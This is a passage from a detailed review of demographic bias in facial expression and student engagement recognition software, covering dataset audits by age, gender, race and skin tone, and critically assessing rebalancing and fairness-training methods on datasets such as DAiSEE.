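Hosseini and colleagues compared four collections of web photographs: AffectNet, RAF-DB, ExpW and Fer2013. They used DeepFace to estimate each person's age, gender and race, then averaged seven measures of imbalance into a score from 0 to 100. AffectNet was the most skewed, at 30.4, and Fer2013 the least, at 27.9. Race had the highest score in every collection, between 31 and 35, and gender the lowest.

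The ranking of the collections is weak evidence. Two of the seven measures make up about two-thirds of each score, and at least one of them doesn't match its own formula. For that measure, which is how much a person's gender reveals about their expression label, the published values are between 26 and 33 per cent. The formula gives about 2 per cent when applied to the paper's percentages for all four collections together. Without those two measures, RAF-DB would rank as the most skewed. The researchers also trained a network on three collections at a time, tested it on the fourth, and concluded that Fer2013 and RAF-DB had more hidden bias than the other two. But some collections may simply be harder, as they acknowledge.

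The model comparison covers seven networks, trained or fine-tuned on about 405,000 images from the merged collections. The table shows each network's recall, averaged over seven expressions, and its largest recall gap between groups for any one expression, in percentage points. The bias score also includes three other fairness criteria.

| Network | Average recall | Gap by age | Gap by gender | Gap by race | Bias score |
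|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER (built for expressions) | 62.4% | 5.6 | 11.6 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| CEPrompt (built for expressions) | 61.7% | 7.9 | 11.6 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 5.8 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 19.0 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 8.3 | 11.8 | 20.5 | 15.6 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 8.5 | 10.9 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 9.4 | 15.4 | 27.3 | 16.7 |

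High accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. The three most accurate networks have larger race gaps than the next three, and ViT has the worst bias score despite coming third for accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that some types of network are fairer than others. ViT's poor score comes mainly from one criterion, the ratio of misses to false alarms, which can vary greatly when either number is small. Without it, all seven networks would score between 10.7 and 12.8, and CLIP would be the worst. Taking the largest of seven gaps also tends to pick out chance results, especially for small groups.

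The small gaps by age are probably an artefact of DeepFace misjudging ages. It put only 0.3 per cent of the images in the under-16 group and 1 per cent in the over-54 group. For *Rethinking Affect Analysis*, Hu, Kollias and colleagues (2024) had two people label the ages in about 20,000 AffectNet images and trained a model to label the rest. They estimated that 12 per cent of AffectNet's training faces show children under ten and 4 per cent show people aged 60 or older. AffectNet supplied about 70 per cent of the merged images, so DeepFace must have classified most of the children as adults. With faces sorted this badly, the measured gap would be small even if the networks did much worse on children.

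### Race and skin tone

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, first checked how many training photographs were posed. They sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, and counted an image as posed if, for example, the person smiled without raising their cheeks, was a recognisable actor in a scene, or stood against a plain studio background. They classed 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample as posed. The criteria are rough, and the researchers sampled equal numbers of each emotion, so the shares in the full datasets may differ. But software trained on these datasets learns from many posed expressions, unlike those of students reading a screen.

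They then ran two networks, one trained on each collection, on FairFace photographs and inspected about 2,650 of the predictions. Many of the faces labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were visibly smiling or neutral.

| Race as observers perceived it | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
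| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

Every other group differed significantly from White faces in the neutral column, and all but Latino faces did in the smiling column. Negative labels were therefore unreliable for everyone, and least reliable for people whom observers saw as Indian or Black.

These percentages don't measure how likely the software is to misread a smiling person, because they also depend on how many people in each group really look angry or sad. Suppose two groups each have 600 smiling faces, and the networks mislabel 5 per cent of them as negative, or 30 per group. If the networks also correctly label 60 negative faces in the first group but only 30 in the second, smiling faces will make up 33 per cent of the first group's negative labels and 50 per cent of the second's. Khan and Stinson would need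 to start from a fixed set of smiling faces in each group to rule out this effect.

Using skin tone instead of race creates another measurement problem. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, trained a small network on AffectNet and found gaps of up to 0.08 in F1 and 0.11 in recall between light, medium and dark skin. Only 52 of their 2,864 test images were in the dark group, six or seven per emotion. They also sorted the same images into skin-tone groups in two ways, one using lightness and the blue–yellow balance of the skin, the other lightness and hue. When the network labelled a dark-skinned face "surprise", it was right 83 per cent of the time with the first method and 12 per cent with the second. The network was the same, so the difference must have come from a few photographs changing groups.

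### Children and older adults

Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five networks trained on AffectNet, including EmoNet, HSEmotion and OpenFace 3.0, on four collections of children's photographs. On the largest, CAFE, with 1,192 images of children aged two to eight, the networks were between 49 and 64 per cent accurate. All five were much less accurate when the child's mouth was open, averaging 46 per cent against 69 per cent for closed mouths. In about two-thirds of the open-mouth errors, the networks labelled the expression "surprise". After the researchers adjusted for differences in the mix of expressions, a gap of 10 to 21 points remained. The networks could make the same error when a pupil is talking or yawning.

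The networks were about equally accurate for Black children (60 per cent) and White children (61 per cent), so darker skin alone doesn't explain the networks' errors. Accuracy for South Asian children was 53 per cent, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and replaced only the final layer, which turns the features into a label. They trained the new layer on 108 of the CAFE children and tested it on 46 others. Accuracy on these 46 rose from 48–66 per cent to 75–91 per cent. They conclude that the features already contain the information needed to recognise children's expressions, but that the original final layer, trained on adults, makes poor use of it.

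The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The new layer learned from children, but also from how CAFE posed and photographed them. When the researchers fitted a layer to three child collections and tested it on the fourth, three networks gained little or nothing on average and the other two got worse. The researchers also had no matching photographs of adults. The same networks were only 44 to 68 per cent accurate on AffectNet's mostly adult faces, so the CAFE results alone don't show that children are harder to classify.

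*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) separates age from photographic style by using the FACES database, which contains studio portraits of 171 adults from three age groups with the same lighting, pose and background. Five networks were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also 8.6 points less accurate on the older faces, so part of the gap comes from the expressions themselves. However, networks trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90 per cent of young neutral faces and only about 30 per cent of older ones, most of which they labelled sad or angry. Human raters were only 11 points less accurate on older neutral faces than on young ones. Since engaged people's faces are mostly neutral, an attentive older learner could easily receive a negative label.

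Wang repeated the final-layer experiment with young and older faces from the same studio. The table shows accuracy on older people who were not in the training data.

| Network and original training data | As released | New layer trained on young faces | New layer trained on older faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 78.2% | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 77.5% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 62.6% | 78.2% | 89.1% |
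| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 60.7% | 73.7% | 87.4% |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 46.8% | 74.5% | 83.2% |

Between half and three-quarters of the total improvement came from a layer trained only on young faces. Part of this gain occurred because the new layers could not wrongly predict "surprise", which FACES doesn't include. The rest suggests that the released layers were poorly suited to studio portraits in general. Training on older faces added another 6 to 14 points, which is the better estimate of what age contributes. It also nearly closed the gap between age groups, so the fixed features were adequate for both.

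*Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) also reports that networks did worse on elderly people, especially for neutral, sad and angry expressions. Biased labels may contribute to this gap. Chen and Joo found that labellers called younger people "happy" more often than older people with the same facial movements, though their data included few older faces. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) reviewed 31 studies from the previous decade, and by Wang's count only six examined whether age affected accuracy.

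### Audits of video

Nearly all these results come from photographs, but engagement systems work on video. Photographs often show a face at the height of an expression, whereas most video frames show a neutral face, a face changing expression or someone talking.

Hu, Kollias and colleagues proposed a common protocol for testing emotion software on six databases, two of which, DISFA and GFT, consist of video. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) had set out the same approach. The researchers labelled each person's apparent race, gender and age. They split the data into training (55 per cent), tuning (15 per cent) and test (30 per cent) sets, kept each person in only one set, and tried to give the sets similar mixes of people. The ranking of existing methods changed with the new splits, so some published improvements may have depended on which faces were in the test set.

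The protocol can't make up for people missing from the original datasets. DISFA has about 260,000 frames but only 27 people, each supplying about 9,700 frames. Dividing the published frame counts for each race by 9,700 gives 22 White people, three Asian people, one Black person and one Indian person. The new split puts the last two in the test set, so a network trained on DISFA sees no Black or Indian faces in training, and its score for each of those groups depends on one person. The researchers' fairness version of the F1 score weights each group equally so that the majority doesn't dominate, but on DISFA it would count one person as heavily as 22. In GFT, everyone is between 21 and 28.

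Aff-Wild2, the video collection used in a yearly emotion recognition competition, is not among the six databases. Hallmen and colleagues used it to test how well EmoNet estimates valence (pleasantness) in adults. EmoNet's agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 on AffectNet photographs, 0.21 on Aff-Wild2 and 0.22 on a set of children's videos. The researchers don't break down the Aff-Wild2 result by gender, race or age, but agreement this low means the estimates are poor for adults as a whole. A small gap between groups on Aff-Wild2 could mean the software is about equally inaccurate for all of them.

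The five networks did no better at labelling expressions in another set of children's videos. They were right on between 30 and 42 per cent of clips, while always answering "happy" would have been right on 34 per cent.

Video datasets made from films can also carry stereotypes from the acting. AFEW takes its clips from 54 films, and DFEW contains more than 16,000 film clips. Khan and Stinson point to research on gender and racial stereotypes in actors' performances. If scripts give men more angry scenes, software could learn to associate men with anger even if every label is correct. Neither Khan and Stinson nor Hosseini and colleagues tested video, and both name it as future work. An audit of film clips would need to separate the software's errors from the roles that films give to different groups.

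### Web data and vision-language models

General-purpose image models learn from much larger collections than AffectNet. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined one of the best known, LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. A sample of about a million web addresses yielded 79,902 usable faces, of which 50 to 60 per cent were of white people. FairFace classified about 60 per cent of the faces as men, and DeepFace more than 70 per cent.

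The researchers also used the classifier Emo-AffectNet to label expressions. Relative to their shares of the collection, men were overrepresented among the faces it labeled angry, and women among those it labeled happy. Ducher's Z, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. Resampling the faces barely changed either figure.

But the resampling tests only whether the sample was large enough, not whether the software was right. Emo-AffectNet was trained partly on AffectNet, where women are also less common among the angry faces and more common among the happy ones. Web photographs may contain this pattern wherever researchers collect them, or the classifier may have learned it from AffectNet and reproduced it on new faces. People would have to label a sample of the LAION faces to find out, and even they might be too quick to call women happy. The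 racial figures are also uncertain, since DeepFace identifies race correctly for only 68 per cent of the faces in the FairFace dataset.

CLIP, which learned to match web images with captions, was the only vision-language model in the comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, and it had the largest recall gaps by race and by gender. It was also the least accurate, and the researchers trained only its final layer, so the gaps may partly reflect a poor fit to the task. CLIP is far simpler than the models that developers now prompt for engagement ratings. An audit of those models would have to present matched faces from each group and compare the answers, because the models' size doesn't indicate how evenly they rate different groups.

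### Do faces show feelings?

All these audits compare software's output with a label, and psychologists disagree about what such labels mean. Most developers follow Paul Ekman, who proposed that people across cultures share the same expressions for six basic emotions. Alan Fridlund argued that facial expressions are social signals that people direct at others to influence what happens next. On that view, a smile may show friendliness or a wish to please, even if the person isn't happy. Khan and Stinson cite a study of judo winners' spontaneous expressions as evidence that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion.

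*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is the best-known version of the objection. They accept that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance, but conclude that the link varies too much between cultures, situations and individuals for anyone to infer a feeling from a face alone. A scowl may mean anger or only concentration, which is a problem for software that watches students.

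Defenders of the link between expressions and feelings point to regularities across large numbers of people. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions tended to occur in certain contexts, such as weddings or sports, and that about 70 per cent of these associations held across twelve world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the study measured contexts and used software to classify the faces. An average pattern across millions of videos is also compatible with frequent mistakes about what a particular person feels at a particular moment.

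The dispute affects what counts as fair, because software can recognise expressions equally accurately in two groups and still detect feelings better in one of them. FACES labels each face with the expression the photographer asked for, and AffectNet uses the expression that labellers saw. Suppose software recognises 90 per cent of smiles in both groups, but happy people smile 60 per cent of the time in one group and 40 per cent in the other. It will find 54 per cent of the happy people in the first group and 36 per cent in the second, and a test based on expression labels will show no gap.

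Khan and Stinson would therefore present the technology as a way to read signals that people intend to send, a narrower claim that an audit can check. Recognising visible smiles equally well across groups is then a meaningful goal, but achieving it would not show a teacher who is happy, bored or confused. Even a visible expression may have no single correct label if groups of observers read it differently. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) recommends recruiting varied labellers and considering separate labels from each relevant demographic group when a majority vote would hide their disagreement. A developer could then check whether a classifier's apparent fairness depends on whose labels count as correct.

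## Can rebalancing or fairness training correct the skew?

Rebalancing helps a classifier find more disengaged students, but it usually also causes more false alarms. The evidence for fairness training is weaker. Fairness training has narrowed gender gaps on the data that developers used for tuning, but in the study that tested most carefully on new people, the gaps for those people grew.

### Making rare labels count for more

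The simplest remedy for label skew is a class weight, which multiplies the penalty for each clip by a number that is larger for rarer labels. In the earlier example of 100 clips with the same blank gaze, observers labelled 24 disengaged. If each of those counts w times, training minimises

−0.24w ln q − 0.76 ln(1 − q)

and the best probability of disengagement becomes q = 0.24w / (0.24w + 0.76). Engaged clips outnumber disengaged ones in DAiSEE by about 15.7 to 1, and with w = 15.7, q rises from 24 to 83 per cent. The program now flags all 24 disengaged students, along with the 76 engaged ones who look the same. In this idealised case, weighting adds no information about who is disengaged. A developer could get the same flags by leaving the training alone and lowering the cut-off from 50 to 6 per cent.

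Oversampling shows the network rare clips more often, so showing a clip ten times has roughly the same effect as giving it a weight of ten. A network can memorise exact copies, so developers usually alter each one slightly, a step called augmentation. Undersampling discards some of the common clips instead.

Focal loss multiplies the penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label and γ is usually 2. This reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.001 for a clip with p = 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.87 for a clip with p = 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on clips the network gets wrong, which include many with rare labels but also many with incorrect labels.

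For systems that predict a continuous score, developers can create synthetic examples with a method called SMOGN. It either blends a rare clip's measurements with those of a similar clip or adds random noise to them. It also drops some common clips. The blended clips fill gaps between real ones, but they don't show how anyone outside the dataset behaves when bored.

### Disengaged clips found on DAiSEE

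Abedi and Khan (2021), in *Improving state-of-the-art in Detecting Student Engagement*, noticed that earlier studies of DAiSEE had reported accuracy on the test set but not which engagement levels the classifiers got right. They rebuilt several of the earlier systems, and none correctly classified any test clip from the two lowest levels. Their own network also failed to do so, despite a record accuracy of 63.9 per cent.

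They then added class weights and, because random batches often contain no disengaged clips, included clips from every engagement level in each batch. The network identified some of the disengaged clips, but with more false alarms and lower overall accuracy. The scheme also relies heavily on very few examples, since each of the 57 "very low" training clips would appear about 24 times in every pass through the data.

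*A Framework for student engagement level prediction* (2023) is more useful to a teacher because it reports how many disengaged clips each method found and how many engaged clips the method wrongly flagged. The table compares these counts with others calculated from Safa and colleagues' confusion matrices. The two test sets differ slightly because of how the researchers cleaned the data.

| Method | Study | Disengaged clips found | False alarms | Flags that were right |
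|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, no remedy | *A Framework for student engagement level prediction* | 2 of 85 | 2 | 50% |
| Gradient boosting, synthetic clips | same | 21 of 85 | 119 | 15% |
| Small neural network, synthetic clips | same | 33 of 85 | 350 | 9% |
| 100 decision trees, equal numbers from each level | same | 55 of 85 | 463 | 11% |
| 100 decision trees, fewer clips from the low levels | same | 21 of 85 | 70 | 23% |
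| Abedi and Khan's network, no remedy | Safa and colleagues | 0 of 88 | 0 | — |
| Recurrent network, augmented clips and ordinal training | same | 34 of 88 | 55 | 38% |
| Convolutional network, augmented clips and ordinal training | same | 30 of 88 | 33 | 48% |

The fully balanced decision trees found the most disengaged clips, but they also raised 463 false alarms in about four and a half hours of engaged test video, or about 100 an hour for each student. Mean squared error, the usual score for regression, would have hidden both the improvement and the false alarms. It was 0.022 for the program that found two disengaged clips and 0.059 for the one that found 55, so a developer choosing by that score would pick the program that almost never detects disengagement.

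Disagreement among the trees can also indicate uncertainty. When the researchers ignored the clips on which the trees disagreed most, the mildly unbalanced version produced 18 fewer false flags and one fewer correct one.

Safa and colleagues reached a better balance by combining three changes. First, they added altered copies of the training clips, multiplying the number of clips in the bottom two levels by ten and in the top two by one and a half. This raised the disengaged share of the training data from 6 to about 30 per cent. Second, they used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give clips with the same label similar internal descriptions. Third, they used ordinal training, which replaces the choice among four levels with three yes-or-no questions about whether the student is above "very low", above "low" and above "high". The second question groups the two rarest levels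 together.

Augmentation seems to have mattered most. The contrastive versions identified none of the clips at the "low" level without it. With it, the recurrent network identified 27 of 84 and the convolutional network 25, and ordinal training raised these counts to 32 and 29. Class weights lowered recall at the "low" level from 8.6 to 3.7 per cent in the recurrent network and from 6.2 to 1.2 per cent in the convolutional one, though each drop is only four clips. Li found that training on the same dataset became unstable when the largest weight was more than about ten times the smallest.

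These results probably overstate performance somewhat. Safa and colleagues merged the tuning set into the training set and describe their augmentation factors as the ones that gave the best result, which would leave only the test clips for choosing those factors. The recall figures also imply 81 "low" test clips for the versions without augmentation and 84 for those with it, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Neither final network recognised any of the four "very low" clips. Even the convolutional network would give about seven false alarms an hour per student, or 210 an hour in a class of thirty, while missing two-thirds of the disengaged clips.

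### Merging levels, or learning only what is normal

Li tried to reduce the imbalance by merging labels. Confusion and frustration were each labelled absent or present, and the lowest two engagement levels became one. Li reports that a very small network trained this way had the highest average macro F1 of eleven methods, 47.7 per cent. But the paper's scores for the four states average 39.6 per cent, which would rank the method fifth. The network also flagged 43 per cent of the confused clips and 47 per cent of the others as confused, which is slightly worse than random.

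In the same comparison, a logistic regression with balanced class weights found 62 per cent of the confused clips, a much higher share than most of the deep networks found, but it also wrongly flagged 62 per cent of the other clips. The weighting had moved the cut-off for flagging a clip, but the model's scores did not distinguish confused clips from the rest. Li suspects that DAiSEE has too few clear examples of these states for any algorithm to do much better, a hypothesis that needs testing on other datasets.

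*Detecting Disengagement in Virtual Learning as an Anomaly* (2022) avoids the shortage of disengaged clips by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, only on engaged students. The program treats a student as disengaged when the network reconstructs the clip badly. On DAiSEE, a recurrent autoencoder had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary classifier built from the same parts. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flags that are correct across cut-offs, was 0.24 for the autoencoder and 0.16 for the classifier, while guessing would give 0.05.

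Unlike class weighting, this method improved the ranking of clips, but it may carry demographic skew into the flags. The network learned normal engagement mostly from the men in DAiSEE and reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour badly, so it could flag an attentive student from a group with few training clips as abnormal. The study doesn't break its results down by gender.

Results for focal loss are mixed. Wu and colleagues compared training methods on CMOSE, scoring each by its average recall across the four engagement levels. Class-balanced focal loss beat balanced sampling with ordinary cross-entropy on four of five network designs and lost on the fifth. Their own method, which requires clips with higher labels to score higher than clips with lower labels, reached 60.9 per cent on their main network, against 53.4 for balanced sampling. They don't report results for a network trained without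 any correction for the skew.

Anand and colleagues report that focal loss raised four-level accuracy on their ECLIPSE images from 41 to 75 per cent. That figure is hard to believe, because the same network with the same loss reached only 50 per cent in two-level classification. In a smaller test on DAiSEE, focal loss left engagement accuracy unchanged at 48 per cent, raised F1 for frustration from 0.64 to 0.69 and lowered it for confusion from 0.68 to 0.57.

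### Training a network to ignore gender

None of these methods deals with group-label skew. Thiering and colleagues tried to stop their engagement classifier from using gender, on the grounds that women in DAiSEE have higher labels than men. Their network feeds the same features from a pretrained image model to two branches, one that predicts gender and one that predicts engagement.

For the gender branch they used the more accurate of their two gender classifiers, the one trained on outside photographs, and froze it. With this approach, developers could add age or another trait without having to label DAiSEE for it. While training the engagement branch, they added a penalty for resembling the gender branch:

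L = L_engagement + λ × ‖θ_e · θ_g‖₁ / (‖θ_e‖₂ ‖θ_g‖₂)

L_engagement is the usual cross-entropy, θ_e and θ_g are the first-layer weights of the engagement and gender branches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is large when both branches rely on the same features and zero when their weights don't overlap. Suppose three features measure hair length, make-up and steadiness of gaze, and the gender branch gives them weights of 1, 0 and 0. If the engagement branch has weights of 1, 0 and 1, the overlap is 0.71. If it has weights of 0, 1 and 1, the overlap is 0.

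The second engagement branch in this example still uses make-up, though, so it can still score women higher. The gender branch ignored make-up only because hair length was enough to identify gender. The penalty thus removes the cues that this gender classifier used, and other cues may remain.

The distributions of predictions for men and women became much more alike. Their correlation rose from 0.897 to 0.999, although correlation is a weak measure when two of the four levels are almost empty. The penalised network's predictions for men and women were also closer than before on the small subset with equal numbers of clips for each gender and level. The F1 results were less favourable.

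| F1 on the validation set | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Men, with penalty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Women, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Women, with penalty | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

With the penalty, women's scores fell considerably at the top engagement level and rose slightly elsewhere. F1 averaged over the four levels was 0.24 for both genders without the penalty, and 0.26 for men and 0.22 for women with it. The network recognised a few "low" clips for the first time, mostly of men, but never recognised "very low" engagement in anyone.

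Accuracy was 54.9 per cent without the penalty. With the penalty, it began at 54.5 per cent and fell to 48 per cent as training continued, although the total loss kept falling. That can happen when the network reduces its overlap with the gender branch in ways that make its predictions worse. Thiering and colleagues don't specify whether the correlation of 0.999 comes from the earlier or the later stage, and they leave the choice of λ to future work.

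The study treats the drop in women's F1 as natural, because women's validation labels are skewed towards the top of the scale and a network that stops favouring women will disagree with those labels more often. This is plausible, but the same drop would occur if women really were more engaged and the network had lost a useful cue. The study can't distinguish these cases, because it has no labels from another source and no test set beyond the validation clips.

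Thiering and colleagues rejected adversarial training, another way of hiding gender, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the features and the main network learns to prevent this. In earlier work by other researchers, the method had sometimes removed the whole face or person from the image.

### Penalising unequal errors

A developer can also try to equalise errors across groups instead of predictions. Fragkiadakis and colleagues did this for student attention in DIPSER, using experts' ratings from 1 to 5. They first compared networks that used video of the face, readings from a smartwatch (heart rate and movement), or both. Each result is an average over ten training runs, tested on the same nine people. Errors are mean absolute errors, and a gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error.

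| Input | Average error | Gender gap | Worst gender | Age gap | Worst age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the training average) | 0.312 | — | — | — | — |
| Smartwatch | 0.313 | 0.068 | 0.357 | 0.096 | 0.364 |
| Video | 0.287 | 0.022 | 0.295 | 0.147 | 0.341 |
| Video and smartwatch | 0.283 | 0.015 | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.328 |

The best network improved on a constant guess by 0.029 of a point, or 9 per cent. Smartwatch data alone did no better than the constant guess. It gave the smallest gap between age groups but the largest error for the worst group, so the smaller gap did not benefit any age group.

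The researchers then added a fairness penalty to the combined network. For each person s, they calculated the average error over that person's clips, MAE_s. They averaged these within each demographic group g to get MAE_g, so that everyone in the group counts equally however many clips they supply. The training objective became

L = L_task + λ (max over g of MAE_g − min over g of MAE_g)

where L_task is a squared error with extra weight on rare attention scores. For the first two passes through the data they left the penalty out, so that the network could learn the task first. They chose λ by its effect on nine validation people, rejecting values that raised the average error by more than 0.02, and settled on 0.7 for gender and 0.8 for age.

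| Measure | Validation, no penalty | Validation, with penalty | Test, no penalty | Test, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Worst gender | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.296 |
| Average error, gender penalty | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Age gap | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| Worst age group | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.348 |
| Average error, age penalty | 0.289 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.292 |

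The penalty cut the gender gap by three-quarters for the people in the validation set, but for the nine people in the test set, both gaps grew and the average error rose. The increase in the gender gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the penalty reduced that gap in four of the ten runs.

The team repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students. The age penalty narrowed the gap for people in the validation set in nine of the ten divisions, but for people in the test set in only two. The gender penalty narrowed it in six and three divisions respectively. A penalty with no effect on new people would narrow the gap about half the time, and would do so in two or fewer of ten divisions about 5 per cent of the time. That figure is rough because the divisions overlap, with only 57 students to draw from. The test results don't support the idea that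 either penalty helps.

The choice of λ explains part of the failure. The researchers chose the value that did best on nine validation participants and measured the improvement on the same nine, which favours values that happen to suit them. The penalty is also very noisy. Each training batch for the age experiment contained one person from each of four age groups, so the "age gap" at each step was calculated from only four people. If people's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 and age made no difference, that gap would still average about 0.2, and training would push the model to remove differences that have nothing to do with age.

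The test gaps also depend on very few people. The test set has only three men and only one person in the oldest age group. That person had the lowest error of any age group and so sets one end of the age gap. The researchers conclude that fairness gains in validation don't reliably carry over to new students, and they call for larger, better balanced samples.

### Reweighting children in a museum

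Acosta and colleagues tested fairness methods on children's attention to a museum exhibit, a touchscreen game about environmental sustainability. Each child's record combined facial movements from a webcam with posture from a depth camera. An eye tracker measured the share of playing time each child spent looking at the game's science information, and children above the median, about 3 per cent, were labelled highly attentive. The labels are therefore balanced and don't depend on observers' impressions.

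One of their two remedies, reweighing, gives every combination of group and label the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

which makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data. In DAiSEE, for example, about 45 per cent of all clips have the top engagement label, but about 58 per cent of women's clips and 39 per cent of men's. Women's top-level clips would get a weight of 0.45 / 0.58 = 0.78 and men's 1.15, so that each gender's weighted share came to 45 per cent. The other remedy, learned fair representations, replaces each child's measurements with new ones that preserve as much as possible except gender.

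The researchers emphasise a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that used both face and posture. Its ABROCA, the area between the girls' and boys' ROC curves, fell from 0.140 to 0.022 with reweighing and to 0.050 with fair representations. Its AUC also fell, from 0.832 to 0.788 with reweighing and to 0.777 with fair representations.

This was one of twelve combinations of model and input. Reweighing lowered ABROCA in four of them, raised it in four and left it the same in four, and the average was 0.117 before and after. In the four unchanged cases, AUC also stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the weights may have had no effect on those models. Fair representations did better, lowering ABROCA in eight cases and reducing the average to 0.091. But some of the lowest values come from models that barely beat guessing, and a model that performs poorly for both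 genders can easily have a low ABROCA.

The fall in ABROCA from 0.140 to 0.022 could be mostly noise. There were only 65 children, each a single data point, and in simulations with 100 cases, chance alone typically produced an ABROCA of 0.08. The tests did at least use children left out of training, through cross-validation.

### Why rebalancing can't repair biased labels

Weighting or duplicating clips changes how much each one counts, but not its label. Suppose that DAiSEE's observers gave women the top level for looking attentive for at least six of the ten seconds, and men for at least seven. A woman who looked attentive for six and a half seconds would be labeled "very high", and a man "high". No weighting of the clips, such as multiplying the women's by 0.78, would stop a network that can tell the genders apart from learning both standards, because each group's labels follow its own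 standard without exception. Reweighing can therefore equalize the groups' weighted label shares while leaving the two standards in place.

Hiding gender from the network could do more. A network that couldn't tell women from men would have to apply one standard to both, somewhere between six and seven seconds. It would then rate some women "high" whom the observers had rated "very high", and a test against the observers' labels would count these as errors. This could explain Thiering and colleagues' results, but confirming it would require better labels for at least some clips. They suggest having a group of people check a small sample of DAiSEE.

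Rebalancing can also multiply mistakes in the rare labels. If ten of the 61 "very low" clips in DAiSEE were mislabeled, repeating every clip ten times would give the network 100 wrong examples from the same few people.

### More varied data and new people

Collecting more examples of disengagement should work better than copying existing ones, and Anand and colleagues designed ECLIPSE to do this. They took still images of students throughout online lectures of up to 55 minutes, and half of the images are in the bottom two engagement levels. The balanced labels did not produce a classifier that works on new students. When training and test images came from different students, the better of two networks separated low from high engagement with 55 per cent accuracy, and guessing would score about 50. Accuracy reached 72 per cent when the same students appeared in both sets, so the networks had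 apparently learned how particular students look when they are bored. The test set had only about 25 students, and a single image contains less information than a clip, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement from balanced video.

Wu and colleagues split the CMOSE clips at random. With about 120 clips per person, almost everyone would appear in both the training and test sets, so their comparison of training methods mostly concerns students the network had already seen rather than new students.

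Wu and colleagues tested whether CMOSE's more varied behaviour improves accuracy on other datasets. They trained a network on CMOSE, retrained it briefly on another dataset and compared it with a network trained on that dataset alone. Accuracy rose from 47.7 to 51.7 per cent on DAiSEE and from 45.8 to 52.1 per cent on EngageWild. The EngageWild figures match 22 and 25 correct out of 48 videos, a gain of three videos. The 51.7 per cent on DAiSEE is close to what a program would score by labelling every clip "high". The study doesn't report how many disengaged clips the extra data helped to find.

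No study has yet shown with engagement video that adding people from a missing group to the training data closes the performance gap for that group. The nearest evidence comes from Ocumpaugh and colleagues, who trained click-based detectors on urban, suburban and rural students. The detectors worked much better when the training data included all three groups.

Augmentation combined with ordinal training has the strongest evidence of working on new people, because no student appears in both the training and test sets of DAiSEE's standard split. The anomaly detector passed the same kind of test. Both results come from one dataset, and neither study reports results by gender. If women's share of the disengaged test clips matched their share of the dataset, there would be about 28 such clips of women, too few to show with any precision whether the improvement extended to women as well as men.

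## What can go wrong in schools, and what does the law allow?

A wrong engagement estimate harms a student only when it changes what a teacher or school does. The better networks on DAiSEE found about a third of the disengaged clips. A teacher who relied on a dashboard built on one of these networks would spend time on the flagged students, many of them attentive, and miss most of the disengaged ones. If the dashboard wrongly rated one group as inattentive, the teacher might ask those students fewer questions or expect less of them. Studies of either effect in real classes are hard to find, so both harms are still hypothetical.

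### How errors could build up over a term

Many schools would look at totals over a term rather than single alerts. Suppose, as in the earlier invented course, that software wrongly flags 17 per cent of attentive men and 4 per cent of attentive women in each lesson, and the school calls in anyone with at least five flags in thirty lessons. If the errors are random in each lesson, about 60 per cent of the attentive men will be called in, but fewer than 1 per cent of the attentive women. If the software misjudges the same people every time, 17 per cent of the attentive men and 4 per cent of the attentive women will be called in. Real errors probably fall between these two cases.

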